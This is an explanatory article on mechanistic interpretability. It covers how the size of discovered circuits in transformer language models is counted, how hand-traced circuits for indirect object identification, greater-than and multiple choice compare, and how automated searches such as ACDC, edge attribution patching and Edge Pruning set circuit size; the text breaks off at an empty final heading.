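# How the size of discovered circuits grows with task complexity and model scale

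## What a circuit is and how its size is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how the components of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that reproduces the network's behaviour on a stated task to a stated degree, and its size is the number of nodes or edges in that subgraph. Reported sizes range from 26 components for one grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to hundreds of nodes for a single prompt in a commercial model. The two figures are counts of different kinds of component, so it is unclear how much they would differ if the components were of the same kind.

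### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which in GPT-2 starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

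The first part of each layer is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the value vector the head takes from that key's position. The head then applies a linear map to the result and adds it to the current position's stream. The second part is an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. In GPT-2, the MLP block reads the stream after the heads in its layer have written to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

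Because heads and blocks only add to the stream, the computation can be read as a graph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) writes the stream at any depth as the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. When a component reads the stream, we can therefore treat each term of the sum as a separate input from the component that produced it. The heads and blocks are the nodes of the graph, and an edge is a direct connection from one node's output to another's input. A head in the first layer has an edge to every component in the eleven layers above it and another to the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that many studies draw such edges between distant layers, although the program that runs the model does not compute them one by one.

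### Ablation and faithfulness

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and GPT-2 Small nearly always gives it a higher probability than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification, or IOI. It measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56 over 100,000 example sentences. The paper traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

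The test of such a claim is to switch off everything else. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with a value that no longer carries the relevant information. The replacement may be zero, or the component's average over some set of inputs, or its value on a different input (resampling). Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant, and they used averages. They took these over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names in them, so that an ablated head would still signal that a name belongs in this place while saying nothing about which name. Faithfulness is how much of the model's task performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

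faithfulness = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated ÷ logit difference of the intact model) × 100%

The IOI circuit scored 87%, which corresponds to a remaining logit difference of about 3.1. A score can exceed 100% if the ablated model favours the right name more strongly than the intact model does, and it can fall below zero if the ablated model favours the wrong name. Some studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, so lower is better. No fixed rule converts between the percentage score and the KL divergence.

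A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) evaluated the same IOI circuit in several ways. Scores were higher when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, with a median well over 100% in one setup. Scores were lower when they ablated with resampled values instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit leaves out. Averaging the percentages of single prompts also gave a substantially higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages.

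The choice of ablation directly affects circuit size, as a toy example from the same paper shows. A two-layer transformer, compiled from a known program, reports what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. The edge from the input to the head in the second layer contributes only information about position, which is identical for every input of this kind. Resampling preserves that information, so the circuit can omit the edge, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge has to stay. The correct circuit is therefore one edge larger under zero ablation than under resampling, even though the model and task are the same and the program is known exactly.

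### Choices that change the reported size

The most obvious choice in measuring a circuit's size is which unit to count. Wang and colleagues counted attention heads and left every MLP block running. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so their count of 26 omits parts the behaviour depends on. Counting MLP blocks as nodes adds at most 12 in GPT-2 Small, while counting single neurons gives 3,072 candidates in each block. Other studies count features, which are sparsely active units that a separately trained dictionary extracts from the activations. Features are the main nodes of the attribution graphs that researchers draw for large models. Depending on the unit, the same computation might count as one node or several hundred.

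The measured size of a circuit also depends on whether a head is counted once or once per token position. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, but Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position. Both percentages are correct. A sentence of 16 tokens has 144 × 16 = 2,304 head-position pairs, so the percentage is 16 times smaller when 26 is divided by the number of pairs instead of the number of heads.

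Separating positions also changes which edges a search finds. If a method ignores position, keeping an edge means keeping it everywhere in the sentence. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored each position separately on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Their circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignored position, partly because scores summed over positions can mislead. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another may score near zero, and an edge with a slight effect everywhere may outrank one that is decisive at a single position. On IOI, letting opposite signs cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while switching to a different subset of the data changed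 3.9%.

Circuit size can be counted in nodes or in edges. Two circuits with the same number of edges can have very different numbers of nodes, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that earlier work gives little guidance on whether a small, dense circuit is easier to understand than a larger, sparse one. Its search method penalises both counts. Edge counts also need to be checked against the edges that were active during the test. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compare two ways of testing a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, and this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In such cases, the reported score comes from a much larger set of edges than the reported circuit contains.

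Papers count the edges of GPT-2 Small differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 156 nodes and 10,296 possible edges, or 658,944 units if each edge is split into 64 channels. The figure of 10,296 matches the number of edges from heads and MLP blocks in earlier layers to attention heads, with one input per head (12 receiving heads × 13 senders × 66 pairs of layers). *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) considers only edges between heads but has 28,512 candidates because it tests the query, key and value inputs of each receiving head separately.

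Circuits also differ in how many prompts they cover. The IOI circuit covers sentences from 15 templates, whereas an attribution graph covers one output on one prompt. A circuit for a whole task presumably needs every component that matters for a fair share of the prompts, so it should be larger than a graph for a single prompt, other things being equal. It may also fit individual prompts poorly. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied widely across prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

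Finally, a circuit's size means little unless we know how faithful the researchers required it to be. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. Requiring 95% would generally give a larger one. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead limit how much the output may change when the search removes an edge. Moving this threshold one step up or down their scale changed circuit size by a factor of roughly two to three, so a difference that large between two papers could come from the choice of threshold alone.

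### The edge count of a whole model

Many papers report the retained fraction, which is circuit size divided by the number of nodes or edges in the whole model. For edges the denominator follows from the architecture. Consider a model with L layers and h heads per layer, and number the layers l = 0, 1, …, L−1. A head in layer l can receive the initial embedding and the outputs of the h heads and one MLP block in each of the l layers below it, which makes 1 + (h+1)l senders. It receives each of them three times over, as query, key and value, and one can ablate these inputs separately. The MLP block in layer l has the same senders plus the h heads of its own layer, and 1 + (h+1)l + h equals (h+1)(l+1). The output receives the embedding and every head and block in the model. Adding these up gives

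edges = 3h · Σ [1 + (h+1)l] + Σ (h+1)(l+1) + 1 + L(h+1)

with both sums running from l = 0 to L−1. The table applies the formula to GPT-2 Small and to GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the same family.

| Edges entering | GPT-2 Small (L = 12, h = 12) | GPT-2 XL (L = 48, h = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| attention heads | 31,320 | 2,203,200 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 30,576 |
| the output | 157 | 1,249 |
| **total** | **32,491** | **2,235,025** |

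*Optimal ablation for interpretability* arrives at the same total of 32,491 edges by grouping them differently, and Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the same total for GPT-2 XL in *IBCircuit*. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Their graph has separate nodes for each head's query, key and value, which adds three connecting edges per head, or 432 in all. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* treats these edges as placeholders and leaves them out, because cutting one has the same effect as ablating the entire head.

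Almost all the edges enter attention heads, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the total number of heads. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads to GPT-2 Small's 144, a little over eight times as many. It has about 69 times as many edges but only about 12 times as many parameters. The formula does not include the width of the vectors, so a model can gain parameters without gaining edges. In the Pythia suite, a set of open models trained on the same data at many sizes, Bayat Makou and colleagues list 80,581 edges for both the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions, since both have 24 layers of 16 heads. The 1-billion version has 16 layers of 8 heads and only 10,009 edges.

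Those totals use another convention. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small, but its listed total is 11,467 edges instead of 32,491. The number fits a graph in which each head has one merged input instead of three, and each MLP block gets no input from the heads in its own layer because Pythia runs the two in parallel. Comparing retained fractions across the two models without accounting for this would give an error of almost a factor of three.

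Because the total number of edges grows so fast with model size, a circuit in a larger model can have more edges but be a smaller fraction of the total. A circuit with 1% of the edges in GPT-2 Small has about 325 edges, while one with 0.1% of the edges in GPT-2 XL has about 2,235, nearly seven times as many. Bian and colleagues tested circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges in GPT-2 XL. The smallest is 1.3% of the model's graph but has nearly as many edges as all of GPT-2 Small.

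The same thing happens in measured circuits. On a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, Bayat Makou and colleagues retained 30.9% of the edges in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 2.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. In absolute terms, the circuit grew from about 410 edges to about 2,260. They accurately describe the result as sparsity increasing with scale, but the edge counts are a better measure of how much there is to understand. Comparing the counts still requires some care, because they chose the pruning threshold separately for each model and the smallest model was poor at the task to begin with.

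Circuit size could grow with the difficulty of the task, the size of the model, or the model's capability, and a given comparison usually tests only one of these. One can hold the model fixed and ask whether a harder task takes more nodes or edges at equal faithfulness, or hold the task fixed and change the model. Tigges and colleagues did the latter for four simple tasks in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the number of nodes tended to rise with model size. However, all but the weakest model ended training at about the same level of performance, so the larger circuits did not come with greater ability on those tasks. The effect of capability is the hardest to isolate, because more capable models are usually also larger and researchers tend to give them harder tasks.

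## Circuits traced by hand in GPT-2 Small and a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers can find a circuit by hand, starting at the model's output and looking for the components that contribute to it directly, then for those that feed them, and so on towards the input. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 did this for three tasks, providing the first sizes to compare here. Two used GPT-2 Small, and the third used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

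### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small ranks the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of their IOI sentences and gives it an average probability of 49%. A simple algorithm would produce the same answers. In the sentence about Mary and John, it would find the names (Mary, John, John), discard John because it occurs twice, and output Mary.

To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues used path patching. This technique replaces what one component receives from one attention head with the value from a run on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. It leaves the head's other connections alone. If the logit difference drops, the connection matters to the task.

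Wang and colleagues began with the connections from heads to the output. Three heads had a large positive effect: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the last position of the sentence, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. As a check, they passed names directly through each name mover's value and output matrices. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

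The name movers attend to Mary instead of John because of four other heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which write to the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads attend from the last position to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for the position where it first occurred. Substituting activations from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong gave results close to a simple sum:

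logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name, and −1 if it belongs to the other name. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name signal does. With both inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so John's logit exceeded Mary's by almost as much as Mary's normally exceeds John's.

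The position signal reaches the S-inhibition heads by two routes. One route uses two duplicate token heads (0.1 and 3.0), which attend from the second "John" to the first. In the other, previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, and induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend from the second "John" to that token. Induction heads are best known for continuing repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. In this circuit they point back to the first "John".

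These heads carry out all three steps of the algorithm, and there are only 13 of them. The published circuit has twice as many.

| Class of head | Simple circuit | Full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 3 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 3 |
| Induction | 2 | 4 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | 0 | 2 |
| Backup name mover | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **13** | **26** |

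The two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names like name movers, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, avoiding large losses when the model is wrong. Another duplicate token head and two more induction heads have less tidy attention patterns and influence the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Heads that had contributed little now contributed the most, and head 10.7 switched from lowering the right answer's logit to raising it. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, while the rest have a mixture of attention patterns. The cause is unknown. One guess is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts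 of a network and so might encourage redundancy.

The number of backup heads depends partly on a cut-off. Wang and colleagues counted a head outside the other classes as a backup head if its effect exceeded 2% after the ablation, a choice they describe as arbitrary. A stricter threshold would have given a smaller circuit that behaved much the same, since they report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference.

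### Why the circuit has 26 heads instead of 13

Measured by logit difference, the 13-head circuit is more faithful than the 26-head circuit. It differs from the intact model's 3.56 by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. This may be partly because the smaller circuit leaves out the two negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated both of these heads in the 26-head circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, higher than the intact model's.

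The case for the extra heads rests on completeness, meaning that the circuit should contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and either is enough. A circuit with one route is perfectly faithful, but ablating that route destroys the circuit and leaves the model working. Wang and colleagues therefore ablated the same set of heads K in the circuit C and in the whole model M, and compared the average logit differences F:

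incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should score low for every set of heads K. There are too many sets to test them all, so the researchers sampled some. The full circuit did well when K was a random set or an entire class of heads, and the simple circuit did clearly worse. For instance, when the name movers are removed, the model's backup heads can take over, but the simple circuit has no backup heads.

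They then built K one head at a time to make the score as high as possible. The score reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the two circuits did about equally badly. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. So 26 heads is too few by the completeness standard, and these tests do not show how many more a complete circuit would need.

The third test, minimality, checks for unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference once some chosen set of other heads is gone. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but their importance varies widely, and a count of 26 gives them all equal weight. Removing backup head 9.0 moved the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after many other heads had been removed. Ablating the four S-inhibition heads together left a logit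 difference of just 0.24.

Later work proposed stricter criteria, including the equivalence test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which requires the circuit and the model to be equally likely to outperform each other on random examples of the task. Passing this test is harder than matching the model's average score. The IOI circuit roughly matches that average but fits many individual sentences poorly. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit was systematically more faithful when the subject's name came before the indirect object's.

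### When both names occur twice

The three-step algorithm fails if both names occur twice, because discarding the duplicates leaves nothing. Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small has the same weakness by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. The model therefore has the weakness that the algorithm predicts, but when both names were repeated it still chose correctly about three quarters of the time, although the algorithm gives no answer.

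Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the 26-head circuit on similar sentences. With one extra mention of Mary, the model's logit difference was 2.12 and the circuit's was 2.72. With two extra mentions, the circuit did far better than the full model, with a logit difference of 3.17 against 1.23, for a faithfulness of 259%.

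Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit as defined, the heads that detect duplicates receive real information only at the second "John", and the ablation replaces their inputs at other positions with averages. They therefore never detect that Mary is also a duplicate, and the S-inhibition heads always suppress John. In the intact model, one of those heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John".

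They then searched for new circuits for the altered sentences. Both new circuits had the same heads as the original, but with additional edges from the extra tokens. Edge overlap with the original was 92% for one extra mention and 85% for two. In this case, a study that counted only heads would have missed the circuit growth caused by a wider range of sentences.

### Greater-than

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the circuit for the greater-than task. Unlike IOI, this task has many correct answers: if the war began in 1732, any two-digit number above 32 will do. They generated prompts by varying the noun (from a list of 120), the century and the start year. They scored the model by its probability difference, where YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit continuation y:

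probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

GPT-2 Small scored 81.7% on average over 10,000 prompts. The ablation replaced activations with their values on the same sentence, but with the start year changed to end in 01. A component given 01 will favour almost any year, including years too early for the real sentence.

Path patching from the output pointed mainly to the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11. These blocks cannot read the start year from its earlier position, so seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend to its last two digits and write that number into the residual stream at the final position. The blocks in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, and the block in layer 11 mostly raises the logits of the first 50 or so years. The block in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three blocks. Two of the heads,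 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads in the IOI circuit.

When only these 11 components and their connections received the real start year, the probability difference was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues report as 89.5% of the intact model's performance. The difference fell to −36.6% in the reverse test, where the circuit received the 01 sentences and the rest of the model received the real ones.

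The 11 components are only the later part of the mechanism. The test left the heads' inputs intact, so any earlier component could help them find the year. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced these inputs back to the MLP blocks in layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which brought the circuit to 18 components with a probability difference of 71.5%. Even then, they left the inputs to the seven heads' queries intact. Tracing further back increased the reported size by more than half, while the task and the performance stayed almost the same.

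They also looked inside the MLP block in layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Replacing the direct contribution of most single neurons had almost no effect. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because each adds a fixed pattern of scores to the possible years, scaled by how active it is, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together roughly produced the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a much sharper one. The other blocks also appeared to spread the computation over many neurons, so a circuit of 11 heads and blocks might contain several hundred relevant neurons, depending on how precise the result has to be.

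Hanna and colleagues located the computation but did not fully explain how the neurons use the start year. The inputs to the MLP blocks arrange the years in order along a curve. Removing that structure had little effect on performance, although it looks like a natural basis for comparing years. The probability difference was still 64.7% after they erased all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs.

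As with IOI, the same core circuit also works on some other kinds of prompt. It recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one MLP block and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

The model also uses the circuit when it should not. If a sentence gives 17YY as the year a war ended and calls for the year it started, GPT-2 Small still predicts a later year, using the same components. On some other prompts, it fails to use the circuit where it would help. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

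### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from school biology to accounting. The model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter (A, B, C or D), and they studied only the second step.

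Smaller models in the same family cannot answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and the models scored 25% at 1 billion parameters, 26% at 7 billion and 68% at 70 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better (32%) when scored on the text of the answer, so it had some relevant knowledge but could not convert it to a letter. Only the largest model beat chance on synthetic questions that required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data and that the task is not inherently hard for a neural network.

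Because heads and MLP blocks only add to the residual stream, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raises the correct letter's score relative to the average of the four. Over 128 questions from six topics on which Chinchilla performs well, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the summed positive contributions. The other 20% came from many components that each contributed a little.

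To check the 45 components, Lieberum and colleagues recorded the components' activations on one question and inserted them into a run on another question with a different answer. The model then gave the first question's letter, with most of its normal accuracy. The faithfulness tests for the GPT-2 circuits instead remove information from everything outside the circuit. The inserted activations already contain the results of all the earlier computation, so inserting them cannot show how many components were needed to produce them.

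The 45 components are therefore the last stage of a circuit whose full size is unknown. Lieberum and colleagues found some of the earlier parts and left the rest for later work. Heads they call content gatherers carry information from the text of the right answer to the final position, and a diffuse set of MLP blocks helps mark each letter's identity. The larger model may have more output components than GPT-2 Small, which had three name movers and two negative name movers with large direct effects on IOI, but Chinchilla's count includes MLP blocks and uses a different cut-off.

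Some single-component results were puzzling. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them and let the rest of the model respond. When the right answer was B, nearly all 45 components seemed to make B less likely. The researchers suspected that other components were compensating, as the backup heads do in IOI, but did not establish this.

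They studied one group, the correct letter heads, in more detail. These heads attend from the final position to the correct letter and raise its logit. Compressing their queries and keys to three dimensions did not harm performance, which suggested that the queries and keys encode something simple, such as "second item in the list". If so, the heads should work with any set of labels.

Tests with altered prompts supported this only in part. Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The queries and keys for other labels pointed in similar directions to those for A to D but were weaker, so the heads seem to combine general information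 about list position with something specific to A to D.

Lieberum and colleagues also described what the heads do in a few lines of pseudocode, with names such as "item number" for the keys, but they warn that these names are only a first approximation. An accurate description would have to state how the heads respond to each kind of label, and would be much longer. The circuit would still have 45 components, which is one reason circuit size is a poor guide to explanation length.

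### Comparing the three counts

| Study | Unit | Count | Model total | Reported score | Breadth of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | attention heads | 26 | 144 | 87% faithfulness (logit difference) | 15 sentence templates |
| Hanna and colleagues | heads and MLP blocks | 11 (18 with earlier parts) | 156 | 89.5% faithfulness (probability difference) | one template, with varied nouns and years |
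| Lieberum and colleagues | heads and MLP blocks at the output | 45 | 5,200 | no faithfulness score; 80% of positive direct contributions | four-option questions on six topics |

The Chinchilla count covers only the final stage, so its small size is not evidence that circuits hardly grow with the model. Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but its 45 components are fewer than twice the 26 heads for IOI and make up only 0.9% of the model's heads and blocks.

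The counts do not rank the tasks by difficulty either. Greater-than has fewer components than IOI, but most of the gap comes from IOI's backup heads, and Hanna and colleagues did not look for backups in the same way. They also counted each MLP block as a single component, even where a hundred or more of its neurons were involved. The scores are not directly comparable either. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods in seven circuit studies, including those of IOI and greater-than, and found that no two studies used the same one.

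The choice of tasks also creates a selection effect. Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because an understandable algorithm solves it. Hanna and colleagues designed a simple task to suit a small model and left out years that the tokenizer handles awkwardly, and Lieberum and colleagues kept to topics on which Chinchilla did well. More recently, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists IOI's single-token answers, controlled templates and existing literature among its reasons for using the task. Tracing by hand is also slow, and a researcher would struggle to finish a circuit with thousands of important heads. Published hand-traced circuits are therefore likely to be smaller than circuits for typical behaviours.

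The templates probably also keep the counts low. Every name in the IOI sentences is a single token, and every sentence has the same basic structure. Ordinary text varies much more, and the altered prompts for IOI and greater-than already required extra edges or nodes. We cannot tell from these studies how quickly such additions would accumulate over a realistic range of text.

Each study traced its circuit in a single model, so none can separate the effect of scale from that of the task. Other researchers have since studied IOI in models of different sizes. The smaller Chinchilla models perform at chance on multiple choice, so they have no working circuit to compare with the one in the 70-billion-parameter model.

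## Automated circuit search and how its settings fix the size

Researchers can also use a program to search for circuits. This makes it practical to apply the same procedure to many tasks and models, which is necessary to compare circuit sizes fairly. But every such program has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps, so the size of the circuit depends on that setting as well as on the model and the task.

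### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, corrupted prompts that lack it, and a threshold τ. For IOI, the corrupted sentences contain three unrelated names. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Put the nodes in order, with the output first and the input last.
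2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from the latest layers.
3. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the predictions now are from the intact model's.
4. If the change is smaller than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Go on to the next node.

With G for the intact model and H for what remains of the graph, ACDC removes an edge e if

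KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, which can build up over thousands of removals.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges at τ = 0.01585, using the change in probability difference as its metric instead of KL divergence. All 68 edges belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. The hand-found circuit came to 262 edges when Conmy and colleagues wrote it out in the same graph. Of the connections from early layers to the heads' queries, they included only those from MLP blocks, because the full set would have made up more than half of the circuit.

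For IOI, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 sentences from a single template. At a threshold of τ = 0.0575, it kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. At τ = 0.00398, about 14 times lower, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which were missing at the higher threshold, but also several heads outside the original 26. The edge counts of the two runs are not comparable, because the first used a coarser graph with a single input per head. The 26-head circuit had 1,041 edges after Conmy and colleagues added the MLP blocks and connected every head in one class to every head in the next.

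ACDC can also miss parts that the model uses. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes the first head it visits, because the second can still produce the output, and then has to keep the second. Real models contain similar redundancy, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, and this kind of search tends to leave out the redundant parts, which can make the discovered circuit smaller.

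### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is impractical for a graph with millions of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient of the task metric L, which might be the logit difference:

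score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as the edge's value starts to move, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. The choice of k therefore fixes the circuit's size in advance, and the search determines only which edges to include.

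Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates tended to overstate an edge's effect by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave a better match than EAP alone.

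The method fails where the gradient is close to zero at the clean value, since the score is then small however much the edge matters. For the same reason it cannot use KL divergence from the intact model as its metric. That divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been ablated, so all its gradients there are zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) dealt with the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their version is called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients:

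score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, with the gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 0, …, m−1

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is usually 5. EAP-IG needs a backward pass for each point but still scores all edges together. As in EAP, the researcher chooses how many edges to keep.

### Edge Pruning

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. In a circuit most of the other edges are missing, and an edge's importance can depend on which ones remain. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore optimised all the edges together. They looked for the circuit C that solves

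minimise the average KL(model, circuit), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the whole graph, and c is the target sparsity, the fraction of edges to remove.

Trying every subset of edges is impossible, so Edge Pruning gives each edge from node j to node i a mask z between 0 and 1. The input to node i becomes

Σ [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j]

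where y_j is node j's output on the real prompt, ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the sum runs over all earlier nodes. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks. A penalty pushes the masks towards the target sparsity, and at the end the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so they added masks that switch off whole nodes, with a separate target.

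"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" tested its method in GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences from 30 templates. The graph has about 32,900 edges. An Edge Pruning circuit with roughly 400 edges (98.8% removed) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with roughly 1,050 (96.8% removed). The model, task, ablation and faithfulness were the same, so the difference in size comes from the search. No method can guarantee that it has found the smallest circuit, so a reported size is best read as an upper bound on the size needed for that faithfulness.

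"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP at the same circuit size, with 96.6% of the edges removed and about 1,100 kept. With 200 training sentences, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Guessing at random between the two names in each sentence would score about 0.69. EAP took 21 seconds on one GPU, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours.

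The methods differed less on simpler tasks. With a single IOI template, or when GPT-2 Small only had to choose between "he" and "she", ACDC and EAP did about as well as Edge Pruning unless the circuit was very sparse. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that approximations that treat edges separately are good enough for simple tasks. If so, a weak search will overstate circuit size more on hard tasks than on easy ones, and part of any apparent growth with difficulty will come from the search.

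### Edge Pruning in a 13-billion-parameter model

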